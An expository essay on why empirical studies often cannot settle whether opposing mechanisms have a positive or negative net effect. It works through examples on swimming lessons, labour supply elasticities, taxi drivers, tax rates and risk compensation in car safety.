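# Why empirical literatures fail to settle the net sign of opposing mechanisms

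## What does it mean for the net sign of opposing mechanisms to be unsettled?

Swimming lessons make a child a better swimmer, which lowers the risk of drowning. They also make the child more confident, and a confident child may swim further out or play by a river alone, which raises the risk. We can't tell from these two facts alone whether lessons save lives on balance.

Many causes have opposing effects. Higher pay gives people a reason to work more, since each hour off costs them more in lost wages, and a reason to work less, since they can afford more time off. Seat belts protect drivers but may also lead them to drive faster, which researchers call risk compensation. Two debates in AI policy also involve opposing effects. One is whether research meant to make AI safe also speeds up the development of more powerful AI, and the other is whether publishing a model's parameters, so that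 anyone can run and modify it, does more good than harm. For pay and safety devices, decades of study have produced good evidence of both effects, but researchers still disagree about which is larger.

The two causal routes are called opposing mechanisms. A component effect is the effect that runs through one route alone. The net effect is the sum of the component effects, and the net sign is positive or negative according to whether that sum lies above or below zero. When one component helps and the other harms, the sum becomes a subtraction:

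net effect = benefit − harm

The benefit of swimming lessons is the number of drownings that extra skill prevents, and the harm is the number that extra confidence causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that lessons for 100,000 children prevent 30 drownings through skill and cause 10 through confidence, a net effect of 20 lives saved. If confidence instead causes 35, the net effect is 5 lives lost. An investigator would find both mechanisms in either case, so proving that benefit and harm are each above zero does not establish the net sign.

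Researchers have evidence on parts of both routes. *Basic swimming or water safety skills training for drowning prevention in children* (Criel, Severijns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies and found some evidence, most of it weak, that training improves children's skills in the water. For the route through parents' confidence, Morrongiello and two colleagues followed 387 parents of two- to five-year-olds through a course of lessons in Canada. According to the review *Using ERIC to Assess Implementation Science in Drowning Prevention Interventions*, parents came to believe more strongly that their children could keep themselves safe, and parents who held that belief strongly thought the children needed less supervision. This evidence is about parents' beliefs and doesn't show whether they then watched less closely.

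A study of deaths can estimate the net effect without splitting it into components. Ruth Brenner and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health compared children who had drowned with similar children who had not, partly because health professionals feared that lessons would make parents less vigilant. NICHD's *Swimming Lessons Do Not Increase Drowning Risk in Young Children* reports that 2 of the 61 drowned children aged one to four had taken lessons, against 35 of 134 in the comparison group. The comparison captures the combined effect of lessons on skill, confidence, parental attention and anything else they change. Morrongiello's survey, by contrast, provides evidence on one component but not on the net effect.

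### Elster's mechanisms and Persson's objection

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known general account of such cases. *A plea for mechanisms* (1998) starts from the scarcity of laws in the social sciences. A law allows one to infer the outcome from the conditions, and Elster argued that researchers without laws need not fall back on mere description, because mechanisms lie in between. *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007) defines mechanisms as causal patterns that occur often and that people easily recognise, but that start under "generally unknown conditions" or have "indeterminate consequences". In *Mechanistic explanation in social contexts* (2012), Johannes Persson labels cases with unknown conditions type A and cases with indeterminate consequences type B.

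In type A, one of two causal chains starts, and nobody knows in advance which. For example, some children of alcoholics drink as their parents did, while others react against their parents and abstain. In type B, both chains start, and their combined effect is uncertain. One of Elster's examples is a tyrant who steps up repression, which makes subjects more afraid to rebel but also makes them hate the tyrant more. Members of the resistance in German-occupied countries sometimes killed soldiers to provoke reprisals, betting that hatred would outweigh fear. The proverb "the best swimmers drown" is also a type B example. Elster considers it absurd as a law but sees a real pattern behind it, since some swimmers gain confidence faster than skill.

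Elster writes that mechanisms "allow us to explain, but not to predict". Overconfidence may explain why one strong swimmer drowns far from shore, and skill may explain why another survives a capsized boat, but neither explanation would have let anyone predict what happened. This is a weakness, because someone with a pair of opposing mechanisms can explain any result afterward, even one that came about in some other way. Elster partly concedes this, granting that it would be better to explain why one outcome occurred and not the other.

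Elster thinks the indeterminacy in these cases lies in what people know, not in the world itself. Research can sometimes remove it. The Roman writer Publilius Syrus held that a small gift creates an obligation and a large one creates an enemy. If he is right, we can predict from the size of a gift whether the recipient will feel gratitude or resentment. What Elster calls a weak law, which predicts the direction of a change but not its size, then replaces the pair of mechanisms. Settling a net sign once and for all would mean finding a weak law.

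Persson objects that research often removes the indeterminacy without producing a law. The swimmers are again an example. Persson's earlier paper *The Best Swimmers Drown* draws on Swedish press reports from the summer of 2006, which attributed some drownings to men who had once swum 2,000 metres in a heated pool and trusted themselves to do the same in a cold lake. Facts about drinking habits, training and water temperature might let an investigator work out whether training raises or lowers the risk for these men in these lakes, but the result would not hold for Australian teenagers. By Elster's definitions, the new account would be neither a mechanism, because it is no longer indeterminate, nor a law, because it applies only locally. The investigator would then be able to explain less after learning more, which Persson rightly finds unacceptable.

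The objection counts against a definition that makes mechanisms depend on ignorance. It counts less against the idea that opposing mechanisms exist, since skill and confidence have their effects whether or not anyone has measured their sum, and Persson accepts that accounts that treat mechanisms as part of the world seldom face the difficulty. For empirical disputes, the objection still raises the possibility that an answer holds only locally. In one of Persson's examples, from economics, a model that traces inflation to growth in the money supply fitted prices in Sri Lanka, but the same study judged it "totally inadequate" for South Korea.

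### Two real causes and no correlation

If the two opposing effects are equal in size, the data may show no overall effect. The philosopher Germund Hesslow made this point in 1976 against theories in which a cause must raise the probability of its effect. His example was birth-control pills, which produce a chemical in the blood that promotes thrombosis (the formation of blood clots) but also prevent pregnancy, which promotes it too.

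In an invented example, 20,000 of 100,000 women who do not take the pill become pregnant in a year, and pregnancy gives 20 of them a clot. Among 100,000 similar women on the pill, none become pregnant, but the pill itself gives 20 of them a clot. The correlation between the pill and thrombosis is therefore zero, even though the pill causes 20 clots and prevents 20 others by preventing pregnancy.

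Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* defines the pill's effect on thrombosis "through" the chemical as the change in thrombosis that would follow if the pill acted only by that route. One can approximate this effect by looking at women who would not become pregnant anyway, for whom the pill adds 20 clots per 100,000 and prevents none. Elster recommends the same approach in general, measuring one effect in a situation where the other should not occur.

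Holding an intermediate step fixed blocks the route that runs through it, so the resulting estimate is no longer the net effect. Weinberger recalls an example from the philosophers Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober, in which you phone a friend, the phone rings, and the friend picks up. If the ringing is held fixed, your call makes no difference to whether the friend picks up, even though it caused the friend to answer. Two careful studies of the pill could therefore report different signs and both be right, if one holds pregnancy fixed and the other does not.

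In the invented figures, the net sign can also depend on who takes the pill. In a group where 40,000 of every 100,000 women would otherwise become pregnant, the pill prevents 40 clots and causes 20, but among women with no chance of pregnancy it only causes clots.

### How researchers estimate a net effect

The cleanest method is a randomised trial. Researchers assign people by chance to receive a treatment or not, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by luck, and then compare the outcomes. Thirteen of the 33 studies that Criel and colleagues reviewed were randomised trials, but none of the thirteen supplied the evidence on drowning deaths. Drowning is rare, so a trial would probably need many thousands of children to detect a difference in deaths.

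That evidence comes from weaker designs. Brenner's was a case–control study, which compares the pasts of people who suffered the outcome with those of similar people who did not. Parents who pay for lessons may also fence their pools, so a study of this kind can attribute to the lessons a protective effect that came from the fence. The largest study in the review compared 57,834 children in rural Bangladesh who had taken a programme called SwimSafe with 102,636 who had not. The trained children had a lower risk of drowning, a finding that Criel and colleagues rate as moderately certain. They add that trained children may attempt more rescues than non-swimmers, and that nobody has reported how many drowned doing so.

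Researchers who cannot run a trial sometimes find a natural experiment, in which an event outside the control of the people under study assigns the treatment almost at random. For example, if a city made lessons compulsory for children born after 1 January, researchers could compare children born in December with those born in January.

Any estimate from a sample depends partly on chance. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary across repeated samples, and it halves when the sample size quadruples. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers built such an interval from each of many samples, about 95 in 100 would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so a biased study can have a narrow interval around the wrong number.

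Brenner's team reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of having had swimming lessons among drowned children with the odds among other children. A ratio below 1 suggests that lessons protect. For ages one to four the ratio was 0.12, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.97, so the benefit could be anything from almost complete protection to almost none. For ages five to nineteen the ratio was 0.36, but the interval ran from 0.09 to 1.51, which leaves room for both strong protection and a considerable increase in risk. Researchers call a result statistically significant when the interval excludes the value for no effect, which is 1 here, so only the result for the younger children is significant.

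Economists usually express an effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one per cent change in another. If a 10 per cent pay rise leads people to work 2 per cent more hours, the elasticity of hours with respect to pay is 0.2; if they work 2 per cent fewer, it is −0.2.

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to more precise estimates. Criel and colleagues decided against doing one because the children, the lessons and the outcomes differed too much from study to study.

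### Three situations that people call "unsettled"

Sometimes the net sign is the same for everyone, but nobody has yet measured it well enough. The estimates then tend to have wide intervals that include zero, and larger or better studies should help. Swimming lessons for older children may be one such case, because Brenner's study included only 27 five- to nineteen-year-olds who had drowned.

In other disputes the sign differs between people, places or periods, as it does for the women in the pill example. Precise studies can then find opposite signs without any of them being mistaken, and an average over all of them may describe no actual group. More data of the same kind will make the average more precise without resolving the disagreement. Asking about one population at a time helps, though, as Persson describes, the answer may not apply to other populations.

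A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not establish that the effect differs between the groups. Criel and colleagues report fewer deaths among children up to four who had lessons, and no demonstrable reduction at ages five to fourteen. These results do not show that the effect fades with age. Brenner's two intervals overlap from 0.09 to 0.97, so lessons could protect both groups equally well.

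The remaining possibility is that the net effect is so close to zero that its sign matters little. Narrow intervals clustered around zero indicate this. How close is close enough depends on the stakes. For example, a change of one death per ten million lessons should not decide whether a school offers them. An average near zero can still hide large effects in opposite directions. Elster gives the example of opinion polls, which lead some voters to back the front-runner and others to back the underdog. If the two groups are the same size, polls will seem to have no influence on an election even though they changed many votes.

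A net effect near zero can also be the sum of two large opposing effects on the same person, in which case changing one of them can improve the outcome. Suppose swimming lessons teach children to swim but lead parents to watch them less, and the two effects on drowning cancel out. Lessons that also persuaded parents to keep watching would save lives.

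## Does higher pay make people work more or less?

When a worker's pay rises from $20 to $22 an hour, an hour off costs her $2 more and a 40-hour week brings in $80 more. Economists call her response to the higher cost of time off the substitution effect, and her response to the extra money the income effect. They have published estimates of both since the 1960s, partly because an income tax works like a pay cut and governments want to know how people will respond to it. Fairly weak assumptions imply that the substitution effect makes her work more and the income effect makes her work less, but they don't establish which effect is larger.

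### Splitting a pay rise in two

Suppose the worker also loses $80 a week of other income when she gets her rise, say because a lodger moves out. If she keeps working 40 hours, she can buy exactly what she bought before. Any shorter week would leave her with less money than the same week did at the old wage. For example, 30 hours' work would now give her $580 ($660 in pay, less the lost $80), down from $600. She chose 40 hours over those shorter weeks even on the old terms, so she has no reason to choose one now. Longer weeks leave her with more than they used to, $1,020 instead of $1,000 for 50 hours. She will therefore work 40 hours or more, so the substitution effect can't be negative.

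Now the lodger comes back and she regains her $80. An hour off still costs $22, so the only change is that she is richer. If she spends some of the money on free time, as most people would, she works less. *Labor Supply and Taxes* (Keane 2011), a survey of the field, describes the opposite response as possible in theory but very unintuitive.

The Slutsky equation, named after the economist Eugen Slutsky, adds the two steps together for a small change in the wage:

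∂h/∂w = (∂h/∂w, compensated) + h × ∂h/∂N

Here h is hours of work, w is the hourly wage after tax and N is income from other sources. The compensated term is the substitution effect, the change in hours when the wage changes and other income is adjusted to keep the worker equally well off. The last term, the income effect, contains h because a raise of $1 an hour is worth $40 a week to someone who works 40 hours and $10 to someone who works 10.

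Multiplying every term by w/h turns the equation into elasticities:

total elasticity = substitution elasticity + w × ∂h/∂N

The last term now measures how much a worker's earnings change for each extra dollar of other income, which the economist John Pencavel called the marginal propensity to earn. If it is −0.2, a person who receives an extra dollar earns 20 cents less. A value below −1 would mean that people consume less after a windfall, so the plausible range is 0 to −1.

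### Three elasticities, one of which can change sign

Economists use three elasticities of hours with respect to pay, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The Marshall elasticity is the response to a permanent wage change when other income stays fixed. It includes both the income and substitution effects, so it can be positive or negative. The Hicks elasticity covers the substitution effect alone and is never negative. The Frisch elasticity is the response to a wage change that is temporary or that the worker expected. Someone who knows that her pay will be high this year and normal next year has a reason to shift work into this year, and one good year hardly changes her lifetime income. Because there is almost no income effect, the Frisch elasticity is also positive.

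Keane derives all three from one standard model, in which a worker likes consumption (C) and dislikes hours of work:

U = C^(1+η)/(1+η) − β h^(1+γ)/(1+γ)

The parameter η, which is zero or negative, governs the income effect. The further it is below zero, the faster an extra dollar loses value as the worker gets richer. γ governs the substitution effect, since extra hours quickly become more tiresome when γ is high. β sets how much the worker dislikes work in general.

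She adds hours until the burden of one more equals the value of what it would buy, which gives β h^γ = w C^η. In percentage changes, this becomes

γ × (change in h) = (change in w) + η × (change in C)

Now raise the wage by 1 per cent and call the resulting percentage change in hours e. Earnings go up by 1 + e per cent. If the worker spends all her income, other income stays fixed and earnings make up a share S of the total, then consumption goes up by S(1 + e) per cent. Substituting gives γe = 1 + ηS(1 + e), and solving for e gives the Marshall elasticity:

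e = (1 + ηS)/(γ − ηS)

The Marshall elasticity e is the sum of the Hicks elasticity, 1/(γ − ηS), and the income effect, ηS/(γ − ηS). The Frisch elasticity is 1/γ. When η is negative, the Frisch elasticity is the largest of the three elasticities and the Marshall elasticity is the smallest.

### One worker, two signs

Take a worker with η = −1.25 and γ = 1 who gets 70 per cent of her income from work, so that S = 0.7. Her Hicks elasticity is about 0.53 and her income effect about −0.47. Her Marshall elasticity is 0.125/1.875, or about +0.07, so a 10 per cent pay rise would add about 16 minutes to a 40-hour week. Because the two effects nearly cancel, modest changes in the assumptions can reverse the sign. With η at −1.5, for example, the Marshall elasticity would be about −0.02.

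The calculation assumes that the other 30 per cent of her income doesn't change. Over decades, though, it probably would. When a whole country's wages rise, so do rents, dividends and the pay of husbands and wives. If her other income rises in step with her earnings, S stays at 0.7 and her consumption rises by the full 1 + e per cent, not by 0.7 of it. The response becomes

(1 + η)/(γ − η) = −0.25/2.25 ≈ −0.11

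The same 10 per cent rise now takes about 27 minutes off her week, though her preferences are unchanged. She works more if only her pay rises, but less if everything else she lives on rises too. In this model, with S at 0.7, the two effects differ in sign for any η between about −1.43 and −1.

### Studies of individual workers

The obvious way to estimate these numbers is to compare the hours of well-paid and badly paid people. Pencavel did so for American men in the 1980 census. An extra $10,000 of income from assets went with 46 more hours of work a year, and an extra dollar of hourly pay went with 14 fewer. For a man who works 2,000 hours a year, the Slutsky equation then implies a substitution effect of about −23 hours for each extra dollar of hourly pay, but the argument about the lodger shows that this effect can't be negative. Industrious people probably both work longer and save more,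 which would link assets to hours without either causing the other.

Later researchers followed the same people over time or used changes in tax rates. Keane's survey of the results for men lists 23 Marshall elasticities from work published between 1969 and 2005, two of them averages over eight studies each. Thirteen are positive, seven are negative and three are zero. They range from −0.47 to 0.70, with a mean of 0.06. The Hicks elasticities in the table are all positive and average 0.31, and the Frisch elasticities average 0.85.

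Two of the studies that found no net effect are Jerry Hausman's from 1981, which put the Hicks elasticity at 0.74, and one by MaCurdy, Green and Paarsch from 1990, which put it at 0.07. The opposing effects of higher pay cancel in both studies, but they are strong in Hausman's and weak in the later one.

The Hicks estimates also fall into two groups, with fourteen between 0.02 and 0.13 and eight between 0.27 and 1.32. Keane thinks much of the difference comes from how researchers measured the wage. Many divided a man's yearly earnings by his yearly hours. If he overstates his hours, the calculated wage is too low, so long hours seem to go with low pay even if pay has no effect on hours. Six of the eight high estimates come from studies that asked people directly for their wage. The average estimate is 0.43 across the fourteen studies that asked directly or tried to correct for this error.

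Keane also objects that most of these studies ignore learning on the job. Part of the reward for an hour's work at 25 is experience that raises later pay, so a young worker may barely react to a temporary wage change even if they care a great deal about money. On this view, the usual estimates are too low. Keane (2023), in *Recent research on labor supply*, puts the Frisch elasticity near 1 or higher in studies that allow for learning or for the decision whether to work at all. The elasticity also seems to rise with age. Eric French and John Bailey Jones estimated 0.36 for men at 40 and 1.28 at 60.

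Keane acknowledges that most economists believe the elasticities are lower than he does. Bargain and Peichl (2013), in *Steady-State Labor Supply Elasticities*, gathered 282 estimates from 92 studies of Western Europe and the United States. For men, they found small and generally positive wage elasticities, with the negative ones mostly in older work, though the estimates varied very widely. If authors and journals prefer results of the expected sign, averages like these will be biased toward that sign. Married women respond most, particularly in whether they take a job, but their response has shrunk as more of them work throughout their adult lives.

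### A century and a half of falling hours

People work far fewer hours than their great-grandparents did, although the usual estimate for men, that higher pay slightly increases hours, implies they should work a little more. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2016) report that hours have fallen by a little under 0.5 per cent a year across countries, enough to halve them in 150 years. They can explain the trend with stable preferences in which the income effect of rising wages slightly outweighs the substitution effect. If wages had grown by, say, 2 per cent a year, the implied elasticity of hours with respect to wages would be slightly closer to zero than −0.25. The main exception is the United States since the Second World War, where hours have not fallen on net. Boppart and Krusell argue that economists who built their models around that period mistook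 an unusual case for the normal one.

For a long time, these two good bodies of evidence seemed to contradict each other. Karabarbounis (2026), in *Reconciling Micro Elasticities with the Macro Decline in Labor Supply*, resolves the contradiction in much the same way as the worked example. Studies of individuals compare people who have different wages but the same other income. Over time and between countries, income from capital rises along with wages, which strengthens the income effect. Karabarbounis models households that differ in wages and wealth and finds that one set of preferences reproduces both the small positive elasticity and the large negative one.

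The reconciliation implies marginal propensities to earn within the range that other researchers have estimated from lottery winners, so it doesn't depend on people reacting to money far more strongly than they do. But it shows only that the two findings are compatible. Pensions, limits on the working week and better things to do at home could also have contributed to the long decline, and a 150-year trend isn't enough to separate their effects from that of wages. Taxes and benefits matter as well. Birinci, Karabarbounis and See (2026), in *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?*, include both in their model to explain why about half of the 1990s gap in hours between Americans and others has since closed.

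### Taxi drivers and temporary pay

The effect of a temporary change in pay should be easy to determine, because the income effect almost disappears. New York taxi drivers seemed ideal for a test. Most lease a cab for a shift of up to 12 hours, pay a fixed fee and keep the fares, so they can stop whenever they like. Some days are busier than others, and one busy day doesn't mean the next will be busy too, so drivers should work longer on the busy days.

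Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found that in two of their three samples, drivers worked significantly fewer hours when hourly earnings were high. For inexperienced drivers the elasticity was about −1, as expected if they quit on reaching a daily target. A driver who wants $200 works ten hours at $20 an hour and eight hours at $25. The income effect in the Slutsky equation can't explain this, because one good day doesn't make a driver noticeably richer. They proposed instead that falling short of the target hurts drivers more than exceeding it pleases them.

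The two larger samples contained 1,044 and 712 shifts. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, repeated the analysis with electronic records of 5 million shifts by 8,802 drivers from 2009 to 2013. A simple comparison of hours with hourly earnings gave an elasticity close to zero, or −0.10 when Farber compared each driver's shifts only with one another. But hourly earnings are fares divided by hours, so any error in the recorded hours pushes the estimate down, as it does with men's yearly wages. To avoid this, Farber predicted each driver's hourly earnings from what a separate group of drivers made on the same day. The elasticity was then 0.59 overall, about 0.37 for day shifts and 0.63 for night shifts. The difference makes sense because day drivers have to hand over the cab in the afternoon, while night drivers can choose when to go home.

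Camerer and colleagues had also used other drivers' earnings as a predictor, and their elasticities became more negative, between −0.93 and −1.31 in the two larger samples. Their results may differ from Farber's partly because the method depends on comparing busy days with slow ones, and those samples cover only eight days in 1990 and three in 1988. Farber had 1,826 days to compare.

Farber also tested a popular explanation for why cabs are scarce in the rain, that drivers reach their income targets early. There were 7 per cent fewer cabs on the street in wet hours, and the working cabs had passengers for more of the time. But hourly earnings were no higher, because traffic was slower, so drivers could not have been reaching their targets sooner. Farber guesses that some dislike driving in the rain.

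The dispute has continued, but it is narrower. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, found that drivers are more likely to stop after earning more, and that recent earnings have a much stronger effect than earnings from early in the shift. They suggest that drivers have a target that adjusts during the day, which could explain why both sides found support in the data. *Taxi Drivers’ Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* measures how drivers in Singapore react when passengers cancel a booking or fail to turn up, and the reactions fit a model with income targets. Farber's evidence makes it hard to believe that targets are the main influence on when drivers stop, but they may still have some effect.

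Orley Ashenfelter, Kirk Doran and Bruce Schaller studied New York's fare increases of 1996 and 2004, which drivers could expect to last, and Farber reports their elasticity as −0.2. So in one city and one occupation, the best estimates are that drivers work longer on days when fares are easy to find and work shorter hours after a lasting rise in fares. We would expect this pattern if the income effect is tiny for a good day and large for a permanent raise.

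### Extra money without extra pay

Estimating the income effect alone requires people who receive money without any change in their hourly pay. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; results revised January 2026) reports such a trial in Texas and Illinois. The researchers gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and another 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes averaging about $29,900, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent.

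People who received the larger payment worked 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, with a standard error of 0.6, and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their own yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 lower. That is a marginal propensity to earn of −0.16, or −0.28 for the whole household, since partners cut their hours too. The income elasticities were −0.16 for hours and −0.19 for employment. Most of the time they freed up went to leisure. Wages, job quality and the number of new businesses did not noticeably increase.

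The trial is strong evidence that the income effect is negative for young Americans on low incomes, even though *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) puts the mean effect on employment across 30 randomised US pilots at an increase of 0.8 percentage points. The trial is weaker evidence about surgeons, or about payments that last a lifetime. Participants knew that their payments would end after three years, and people who expect an income to stop have less reason to give up a job.

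Even a perfect estimate of the income effect would not settle the net sign. Suppose an income effect of −0.16 applied to the men in Keane's survey. Adding it to the Hicks elasticity would give a negative total for any of the fourteen low estimates, which run from 0.02 to 0.13, and a positive total for any of the eight high ones. The sign would depend on which group of studies of the substitution effect one believed.

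### What remains in dispute, and what it means for taxes

Few economists doubt that the substitution effect is positive or that the income effect is generally negative, and the long fall in hours across countries is well documented. Economists disagree about how a particular change in pay or tax would affect a particular group. The answer differs between men and married women, between young people and those near retirement, and between a single year and a whole working life. The length of the period matters because many people can't adjust their hours until they change jobs. *Micro versus Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* uses Danish records to trace delayed earnings responses that come through job switches, so a study that stops after a year or two could miss much of the effect.

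Learning on the job can widen the gap further. Keane simulated a permanent 5 per cent tax increase that starts when workers are 20, with compensation for the lost income. Hours were 3.2 per cent lower at age 20 and 20 per cent lower at 60. The reduction grew because working less in one year means less experience and lower pay in the next.

For tax policy the size of the elasticity matters as much as its sign. Suppose a government wants to collect as much revenue as possible from top earners and gives no weight to the money it leaves them. A higher rate takes more from each dollar they earn but gives them a reason to earn fewer dollars. Keane gives the rate at which the two balance:

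τ = 1/(1 + a × e)

Here e is the elasticity and a describes how incomes are spread within the top bracket. If the bracket starts at $500,000 and people in it average $1 million, a is 2. Most estimates lie between 1.5 and 2. Keane calculates these rates:

| Elasticity (e) | Best top rate if a = 1.5 | Best top rate if a = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 63% |
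| 0.5 | 57% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 33% |
| 2.0 | 25% | 20% |

For a top bracket, the Hicks elasticity matters most, and nobody disputes its sign. A tax rate that applies only above $500,000 reduces what the next hour pays but takes little from someone who earns $510,000, so the income effect is small. With a at 1.5, the low group of Hicks estimates implies a best rate of 84 per cent or more, while the highest estimate, 1.32, implies about 34 per cent, so economists who agree on the sign can still recommend rates 50 points apart.

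The sign of the Marshall elasticity matters when a government taxes all earnings at one flat rate and spends the money on something that doesn't affect how much people want to work, such as defence. Taxpayers are then poorer, so both the income and substitution effects operate. If the elasticity is positive, the tax reduces work. If it is negative, people work more to make up for what they lost, and the formula for the revenue-maximising rate, 1/(1 + e), gives a rate above 100 per cent. That would mean revenue keeps rising however high the tax goes, which can't be true at very high rates. If the government instead returns the money as equal payments to everyone, people on average get back what they lost, and the Hicks elasticity is the relevant one again.

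A tax can also do harm when its net effect on hours is zero. A worker whose two effects cancel works the same hours after a tax rise, but the tax still distorts her choice, and she would be better off paying the same amount as a fixed sum. Economists call this loss the efficiency cost, which depends on the substitution effect. Sören Blomquist's 1983 study of Swedish men found a Marshall elasticity of only 0.08 and a Hicks elasticity of 0.11, but still estimated the efficiency cost of Sweden's progressive income tax at 12 per cent of the revenue, against 2 per cent for a flat tax.

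## Do safety measures make people take more risks?

The driver of a safer car can drive as before and be less likely to die, or she can give up some of that safety to arrive sooner. If she speeds up, the car protects her better in each crash but she crashes more often. Researchers have looked for this kind of risk compensation among motorists, racing drivers, cyclists and drug users. They often find some, but rarely enough to cancel the protection. The hardest cases are those in which the extra risk falls on people the device doesn't protect.

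### Peltzman's argument

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded dashboards, dual brakes, windscreens that resist penetration and steering columns that absorb energy. Engineers' studies, which assumed that people would drive as before, implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people would drive differently, because drivers trade safety against what he called "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and the like, and a safer car lets them drive more intensely at the same risk.

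LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, turns the argument into a small model:

driving intensity = S × accident risk

The driver's risk is her driving intensity divided by S, the quality of the car's safety equipment. She likes intensity and dislikes risk, and her satisfaction is (1 − risk) × intensity. Since intensity equals S × risk, her satisfaction is S × risk × (1 − risk), which is highest at a risk of 50 per cent whatever the value of S. (The textbook uses unrealistically high risks to make its graphs readable.) Suppose better equipment doubles S from 1 to 2. If she kept her intensity at 0.5, her risk would halve to 25 per cent, but she prefers to double her intensity, which keeps her risk at 50 per cent.

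The substitution and income effects from the study of pay also apply here. Extra intensity now adds less risk than before, so she accepts more risk to get more of it. But she is also better off, and people who are better off want less risk. In this model the two effects on risk cancel exactly.

The two effects cancel because of the formula for satisfaction, which isn't based on how real people drive. Suppose the driver's satisfaction is instead −1/intensity − 4 × risk, so that extra speed matters less to her the faster she already goes. Her best choice is still a risk of 50 per cent when S is 1, but about 35 per cent when S is 2, so she gives up about two-fifths of the possible gain in safety. Theory allows either a full or a partial offset, so we need data to measure its size.

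### Peltzman's test and its critics

Using US accident data from 1947 to 1972, Peltzman estimated how deaths had varied with income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers, the cost of accidents and a time trend before the rules came in, then projected those relationships forward (Vrolix 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). Actual deaths after the rules were no lower than the projection, and Peltzman concluded that the offset was "virtually complete". The figures over time also suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. The cross-sectional data, which compare places at one time, did not suggest this.

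If the engineers were right about the devices, a complete offset means that drivers had about 20 per cent more crashes of the same severity, or a smaller increase in crashes that were more severe. That is a large change in behaviour to infer from a projection. Any other factor that raised deaths in the late 1960s but was missing from the model would look the same as reckless driving.

Critics focused on this weakness. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several researchers had found large reductions in deaths among people in crashes, while Peltzman relied on trends in published totals. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used detailed records of 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978, and adjusted for the type and age of each vehicle. The safety standards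 were associated with far fewer occupant deaths per mile and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. Risk compensation predicts an increase in those collisions. The standards saved an estimated 37,000 lives.

Robert Crandall and John Graham stayed closer to Peltzman's approach. They extended the series to 1981 and added variables such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads and motorways. According to Vrolix, they found signs that the rules had increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but the increase was much smaller than the fall among occupants. Some drivers probably did take more risks in response to the rules, as Peltzman argued, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

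### How many extra crashes cancel a safety device?

Suppose a device cuts occupants' deaths per crash by 20 per cent. If drivers respond by having 10 per cent more crashes, occupant deaths fall by only 12 per cent, because 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. The extra crashes cancel two-fifths of the device's benefit. Occupant deaths return to their old level only if crashes rise by 25 per cent, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

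Pedestrians get no protection from the device, so their deaths rise in step with crashes. Say that before the device 100 people died each year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot:

| Rise in crashes | Deaths in cars | Deaths on foot | All deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64 | 20 | 84 |
| 10% | 70.4 | 22 | 92.4 |
| 19% | 76.2 | 23.8 | 100 |
| 25% | 80 | 25 | 105 |

Total deaths are now unchanged at a rise of about 19 per cent, though any rise increases pedestrian deaths. Between 19 and 25 per cent, the device reduces deaths among people in cars but increases deaths overall, so a carmaker who counts customers and a mayor who counts everyone would report opposite signs from the same crashes.

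More generally, if the device prevents a fraction e of occupants' deaths in each crash, and occupants make up a share s of all deaths, the break-even rise in crashes is

se/(1 − se)

With e at 0.2 and s at 0.8, the rise needed is 0.16/0.84, or 19 per cent. It grows quickly as devices become more protective. With e at 0.6 and s unchanged, crashes would have to rise by 92 per cent. Very protective devices are therefore unlikely to do net harm unless they change behaviour enormously or put many bystanders at risk.

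A rise in crashes is a partial offset if it stays below the break-even point and a full offset if it reaches it. People often call both "the Peltzman effect", but the economist David Henderson, who heard Peltzman present the original results, argues on Econlib that the term implies only some offset. To persuade sceptical students, Henderson told them about slowing from at least 65 miles an hour to 55 on the motorway while his seven-year-old daughter unbuckled to fetch a book. The story makes some offset plausible without suggesting that it is large.

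### Wilde's risk homeostasis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made the much stronger claim that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay near it, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. He called this risk homeostasis. In his theory, if a new device makes people feel safer than they wish to be, they take more risks until they are back at their target, so they completely offset any safety measure that doesn't change the target. Wilde thought that only changing how much risk people want to take would work, for example by rewarding drivers who have not crashed or punishing those who have.

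Supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped at once. Insurance claims fell by 40 per cent for six weeks and then returned to normal, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), a blog post by a writer on the physics of racing. The post says deaths took two years to return to their old level, while Vrolix reports that accident rates recovered within one. The episode shows that frightened drivers take more care. It doesn't show that they have a fixed target level of risk, because once Swedes had got used to driving on the right, the roads were about as dangerous as before and they had no reason to be more careful.

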